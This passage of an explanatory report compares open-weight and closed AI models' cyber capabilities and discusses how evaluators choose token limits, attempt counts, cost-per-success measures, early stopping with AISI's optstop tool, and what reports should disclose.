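| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four domains | As above, or 300 messages on ExploitBench | Odds of solving a task | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 1 million weighted tokens or 300 messages | Odds of solving a task | About 4 months |
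| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 70 capture-the-flag tasks | 2.5 million total tokens | Share of attempts that succeed | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 capture-the-flag tasks | 2.5 million total tokens | Share of attempts that succeed | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | The Last Ones | 100 million total tokens | Steps completed | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | Presumably varies by benchmark | Index score | 6–7 months |

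CAISI's figure of 8 months is for DeepSeek V4 Pro across all five domains, while AISI's 4 to 7 months is for GLM-5.2 on cyber tasks, so the figures don't conflict. The two bodies measured GLM-5.2's cyber ability separately, using different tasks and very different token limits, and both matched it with Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. AISI's matches on capture-the-flag tasks also held at 50 million tokens.

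Task length made more difference. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on the range The Last Ones, where it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has few ranges, and it can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked a particular skill or lost track of the task during a long attempt. On the same range, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than a closed model seven months older, so its gap there was probably more than seven months.

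Lee and Barry made their estimate three months later, for a newer model. By then, open-weight models had to match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. AISI had warned that its July result didn't predict whether open-weight models would do so.

Estimates of the gap in general ability vary more. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, when CAISI reported eight. Epoch's figure is an average for the leading open-weight models since January, while CAISI's is for one model, and the two use different benchmarks. On a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, Epoch found a gap of about seven months. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *How far behind are open models* cites a METR time horizon of 58 minutes for Kimi K2 in November 2025, about the same as for Claude 3.7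 Sonnet, which was then nine months old.

The choice of release date can also move an estimate by a month. According to AISI, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 but did not publish its weights until November. The model matched Claude Mythos 5, which came out in June, so it was four months behind if measured by its release and five months behind if measured by the publication of its weights.

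## How should a tester choose the token limit and the number of attempts?

The right token limit depends on what the test is for. To find the most that a well-funded user could get from a model, a tester should raise the limit until the model stops solving new tasks. To find what an ordinary user could afford, the tester should choose a budget and set the limit at the number of tokens it buys. To track change over time, the tester should give every model the same limit. The number of attempts depends mainly on how rare a success the tester needs to detect, and can run into the hundreds per task for rare successes.

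### Three aims

A very high token limit is most justified when officials must decide whether a model is safe to release, because well-funded groups can spend far more on an attempt than testers usually do. AISI also points out that a capability too expensive for most people today may become widely affordable later, when the model is already in use.

A lower token limit is better for judging what people with little money could do. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* argues that skilled, well-resourced groups can already attack specific targets without AI. AI would make a bigger difference if it let less capable people attempt complex attacks on many targets. For these people, $100 or $1,000 is a more realistic budget than the cost of the longest attempt a government can run.

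When a tester is tracking change, keeping the token limit constant matters more than which limit they choose, because differences in results then reflect the models. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same limits across a wide range, because a comparison at one low limit can miss much of newer models' improvement.

One set of long attempts can serve all three aims, since a success curve also shows the results at lower limits. But in a July 2026 note on measures of ability, METR warns that this works only if the model would have behaved the same way under a lower limit. A model that is told its limit may plan differently when the limit is lower, as a person would with a day for a job instead of a week. METR says the size of this effect is unclear.

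### When the limit changes a decision

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that succeeds on at least 20% of attempts at a set of dangerous tasks. AISI's hypothetical model succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, so whether it reaches the threshold depends on the token limit. If its success rate rises by the same number of percentage points each time the limit doubles, it reaches 20% at about 14 million tokens. A tester who stopped at 10 million would report 17.5%, and the developer could release the model without the safeguards.

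A success rate above the threshold is conclusive at any token limit, provided that the successes are genuine and there are enough attempts. If the rate is below the threshold but still rising with the token limit, the model might exceed it at a higher limit. A tester can therefore start with a low limit and pay for longer attempts only if the model stays below the threshold. The threshold also needs to include a token limit or a budget, because "20%" alone doesn't define how much effort the model may use.

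### Cost per success

Irregular proposes reporting cost per success, the total cost divided by the number of successes, alongside the success rate. In one of its cyber challenges, a leading model succeeded in 1.7% of attempts, at an average cost of $3.81 each. The cost per success was

$3.81 / 0.017 ≈ $224.

Many people could afford $224 for a success, even though the model succeeded in only 1.7% of attempts. In a longer challenge, each attempt cost $40.18 and 4.16% succeeded, so a success cost about $965. Irregular argues that testers should treat such tasks as practically solved.

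The $224 is an average. If attempts are independent, spending that much gives about a 64% chance of at least one success, and spending about $670 gives a 95% chance. The estimate is also imprecise when successes are rare. If the 1.7% came from one success in 60 attempts, for example, the 95% interval for the average cost would be roughly $43 to $1,300.

In the longer challenge, successful attempts cost $7.15 on average, so most of the money went on failures that ran much longer. The 4.16% success rate is one in 24. If only one attempt succeeded, stopping all 24 at $7.15 would have preserved that success and cut the cost per success to at most $172.

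Cost per success can therefore fall and then rise as the limit grows. The model almost never succeeds when the limit is very low, and the tester pays to continue attempts that can no longer succeed when it is very high. The table shows this pattern for AISI's hypothetical model, assuming that the success rate rises steadily with each doubling of the limit and that every failed attempt runs to the limit.

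| Token limit | Success rate | Average tokens per attempt | Tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 million | 2.8% | 1.5 million | 54 million |
| 2 million | 5% | 2 million | 39 million |
| 3 million | 8% | 2.9 million | 36 million |
| 10 million | 17.5% | 8.9 million | 51 million |
| 50 million | 30% | 38.8 million | 129 million |

AISI suggests that testers look for the lowest point on this curve to get a good estimate of capability without overspending. For this model, the lowest point is at about 3 million tokens, where the success rate is only 8%. That limit works well for estimating what a success would cost a user who can keep retrying, but poorly for finding the most the model can do.

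As with pass@k, testers should calculate cost per success for each task separately, because retrying doesn't help with tasks that the model never solves.

Irregular says the measure best fits attackers who can try many targets, repeat failed attempts and lose little when they fail. If one failure would alert the defenders, the chance of success within the first few attempts matters more than cost. An attacker may have better tools than the tester, so Irregular recommends a safety margin. It also advises reporting token counts alongside dollar costs, since a challenge that costs $500 to solve today might cost $50 in a year.

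If the model never succeeds, the tester can't calculate a cost per success but can report how much it spent before stopping. Failure after spending $10,000 is much stronger evidence that the model can't do the task than failure after spending $2.

### Testing until more tokens stop helping

METR usually tests until the success rate levels off. Its July note calls this point a "practical plateau", and the score there is roughly the score at the highest reasonable level of spending. The rule suits a tester who wants to know the most a model can do, but it gives no stopping point if the success rate keeps rising.

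AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", the token limits at which a model's reach, the share of tasks it can solve at all, stops growing. If a model could solve 50 of 71 tasks at 10 million tokens, 55 at 25 million and still 55 at 50 million, its minimum informative budget would be about 25 million. AISI has not yet published an exact rule that specifies, for example, how far the limit must rise without the model solving more tasks.

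Reach can level off before the success rate does, because a model may keep getting more reliable on tasks it can already solve. A minimum informative budget would then show which tasks the model can solve but understate how often it succeeds. The budget would also need updating for new models, which may keep solving more tasks at token limits where older models leveled off.

METR's note sets out several other ways to describe a model whose score depends on spending. Here is how some of them would apply to AISI's hypothetical model:

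| Measure | What it reports | AISI's hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | The success rate at one limit | 5% at 2 million tokens |
| Score at a plateau | The success rate once more spending barely helps | Not reached by 50 million tokens |
| Spending at a fixed score | The tokens or money needed to reach a target | About 14 million tokens for 20% |
| Returns to spending | The gain from additional tokens | 5.4 points per doubling |
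| Expenditure horizon | The largest budget at which the model matches a human given the same budget | Needs results from humans |

METR mostly avoids recommending one measure over another, though it considers a plain score adequate when extra spending hardly changes it. The spending needed to reach a fixed score suits questions about affordability, but it has no finite value if the model can never reach that score. It can also miss progress among the most capable models, because new models often reach scores that older ones could hardly have reached however much was spent.

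The expenditure horizon relies on models tending to do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. If a model and a human expert do equally well with $500 each, and the human does better with anything more, the horizon is $500. The measure can't be used once the model does better at every budget.

### Forecasting from cheaper attempts

A tester who can't run long attempts can try to extrapolate the success curve from shorter ones. AISI is developing methods for this and says their reliability is an open question.

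Even if the curve is a straight line, chance can make the forecast imprecise. This could happen if a tester ran 355 attempts with AISI's hypothetical model and extended a line through two points on the curve to predict the result at 50 million tokens.

| Attempts run up to | Points used for the line | Predicted success rate at 50 million | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million tokens | 2 and 4 million | 30% | ±11 points |
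| 10 million tokens | 2 and 10 million | 30% | ±7 points |
| 50 million tokens | None (measured directly) | 30% | ±5 points |

These margins treat all attempts as independent, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. They also assume that the line stays straight, which may not hold. In METR's test of Claude Opus 4.5, the curve was still rising at 8 million tokens but was almost no higher at 32 million. The 10 million limit still looks like a good compromise, since it uses less than a quarter of the tokens of the full test. A few full-length attempts on the hardest tasks would help check the forecast.

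### How many attempts to run

If a model succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, the number needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success is

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p), or roughly 3 / p when p is small.

| True success rate | Attempts needed |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1.7% | 175 |
| 1% | 299 |

AISI often gives a model five attempts per task. With that many, a tester can be 95% sure of seeing at least one success only if the model succeeds at least 45% of the time. Giving each of AISI's 71 capture-the-flag tasks 59 attempts, at an average of $10 per attempt, would cost about $42,000. Testers looking for rare successes therefore have to concentrate on the few tasks where a success would matter most.

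For an average success rate, more tasks usually help more than more attempts. With m tasks and n attempts at each, the standard error is approximately

√((B + W/n) / m),

where B is the variance in success rates between tasks and W is the average variance from chance within a task. More attempts reduce only the second part. Suppose the model averages 50% and its success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 35 points. With 70 tasks, going from five attempts to ten lowers the standard error from 4.6 points to 4.4. Using the same 700 attempts on 140 tasks, with five at each, lowers it to 3.3.

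This calculation applies when the tasks represent a wider group of similar ones. If a tester cares only about these particular tasks, B drops out of the calculation and extra attempts are more useful. NIST's AI 800-3 describes a statistical approach that often measures this uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and illustrates it with results from 22 models on three benchmarks.

### Stopping early with optstop

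Most testers fix the number of attempts in advance and use the same number for every task. They may run ten attempts at a task that the model always solves, even though ten is too few for a task with unpredictable results. In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a free tool that works with its Inspect software and decides during a test when to stop repeating a task.

Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the procedure:

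1. The tester sets the maximum number of attempts and the precision required. A setting of 0.05 asks for an estimate within about 2.5 percentage points either way.
2. The scaffold runs the tasks in random order, so that early results aren't mostly from easy or hard ones.
3. After each batch, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that should contain the true success rate with a chosen probability (97% by default). It does this for each task and for the whole set of tasks, where it combines information across tasks.
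4. It stops testing a task, or the whole set, once the interval is narrow enough. It can also stop if the interval has almost ceased to shrink.
5. If neither happens, the test runs to the planned maximum.

The greatest danger is stopping before a rare success appears, so when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop treats the interval as five times wider than it is. With a setting of 0.05, the real interval must be narrower than one percentage point. The second stopping rule also becomes five times stricter.

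Pilditch tested optstop with three types of score, each at low, medium and high performance. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, mostly with 200 tasks and ten attempts at each, or 2,000 attempts in total. Every attempt ran, while optstop recorded when it would have stopped. Stopping then would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and 81% on average. It would have changed the scores by an average of 0.6 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.2 points at most.

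These savings may not carry over to government tests of agents. Pass/fail tests saved less on average than tests with graded scores, and the smallest saving on a pass/fail test was 59%. A 59% saving would still leave about 800 attempts, more than twice the 355 in AISI's whole capture-the-flag suite. Pilditch acknowledges that smaller tests leave less room to stop early, though AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that cutting even a few long attempts can save a lot of money.

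The tool can also stop early without reaching the requested precision. With about 800 pass/fail attempts and a success rate near 50%, a 97% interval would be at least 7 points wide, compared with the 5 points requested. The tool probably stopped in that case because the interval was barely shrinking.

The safeguard for rare successes, which Pilditch tested separately, played no part in the main experiment because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time. Irregular's challenge with a 1.7% success rate would also fall above the default cut-off, even though Irregular considers it practically solved. A tester looking for such rare successes should raise the cut-off or turn off early stopping on the tasks that matter most.

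AISI suggests trying optstop first on a completed test, then alongside a full test, and only then letting it stop attempts. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues also argue in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that testers should decide during a test how much data is enough, since ranking models and checking a single model during development need different amounts.

Neither method shows whether the token limit is high enough, but AISI says a tester can treat different token limits as separate groups and decide separately when to stop each one.

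### Objections to very high limits

Cost is the most obvious objection to a high token limit, since some tests now need hundreds of millions of tokens. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, by MIRI, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that gains from extra tokens diminish and eventually level off. Its evidence is a plot of many models' benchmark scores against the tokens they used.

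Diminishing returns from each extra token are compatible with AISI's finding of steady gains per doubling of the token limit. With steady gains per doubling, an extra token at 50 million adds only a twenty-fifth as much as one at 2 million, but the total gain between those points can still be large enough to cross a risk threshold. Diminishing returns do justify keeping the longest attempts for the hardest tasks, as AISI now does.

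Another objection is that a high limit can let a model succeed by retrying with help that real users lack. METR's note quotes a review by Kapoor and colleagues, who found that AlphaCode, an early programming system, solved almost no problems on the first try but over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. Someone has to recognise the correct answer among those tries. In the cyber tests that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, the scaffold signalled to the model when it had succeeded.

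For questions whose answers are hard to check, a tester interested in ordinary use should withhold feedback and score the answer that a user would receive. This matters less for cyber tasks, where attackers can usually check for themselves whether an attempt worked.

Attempts with high limits also take time, and developers may want to release a model within days or weeks. Running attempts in parallel helps, but it can't shorten a single long one, and GPT-6 Astra typically needed nearly two days to solve Zero Energy. Testers can report low-limit results while the long attempts continue, as long as they call those results provisional. If the developer releases the model before the long attempts finish, the later results can inform only decisions about safeguards or access after release. This seems the most serious of the three objections, since more money does not fully solve it.

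### What official guidance asks for

CAISI published NIST's voluntary draft guidance, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2*, a public response, praised its coverage of limits on agents' tokens, time and cost, and of when to stop open-ended tasks. Princeton University researchers used their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) to submit their findings on agents' reliability, which testers can't measure with a single attempt per task.

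The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) builds on that draft. It advises testers to decide the purpose of a test first, because every later choice depends on it. They should always score models by the same criteria, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model if the aim is to find its best performance. *Best Practice* sets no token limit or number of attempts. It recommends starting with a small trial, calculating how many tasks are needed to detect a difference, and balancing precision against cost. It says it is still an open question whether cheaper versions of tests count as good practice.

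It recommends that testers adjust settings on one group of tasks and report results from another, starting with 70–80% of tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. This applies to token limits because a tester who tries several and picks the one with the best result on the final tasks will bias that result. With 71 tasks, though, this split would leave only 14 to 21 for the final test, so small suites may need a different division. Testers can avoid picking one limit by publishing the whole curve of success rate against token limit.

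The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI applies to developers rather than government testers, and only its Safety and Security chapter deals with the most capable models. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use state-of-the-art methods to bring out a model's abilities, matching both what potential misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. One example is adapting the amount of computation during a test. This suggests high token limits if the likely misusers are well funded, but the requirement as summarised contains no figure.

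*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. A low success rate at a tight token limit would rarely rule one out. Signing the code is voluntary, and developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the underlying rules apply from August 2025, and the European Commission starts enforcing them in August 2026.

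### What a report should disclose

The recommendations from AISI, McFadyen and colleagues, Irregular and the international network overlap a good deal. Together with the problems described above, they suggest that a report should include:

- the purpose of the test and the kind of user that the token limit represents;
- every limit on tokens, turns, time and money, with an explanation of which tokens count and whether the model knew its limit;
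- the exact model version, the company that ran it, its reasoning settings and whether its safeguards were on;
- the scaffold, including its tools, internet access and method of compaction;
- the number of tasks and attempts, and any rule for stopping early;
- the definition of success, the number of answers allowed and any feedback to the model;
- the success curve, with its uncertainty and the share of failed attempts that reached the limit;
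- the total cost, the cost per success and the amount spent on tasks that the model never solved, with the date of the prices.

Most of these items take only a sentence or a table row, and the tester already has the information. The success curve takes more work, but a tester who is short on time should prioritize it, because readers can't reconstruct it from the other items.
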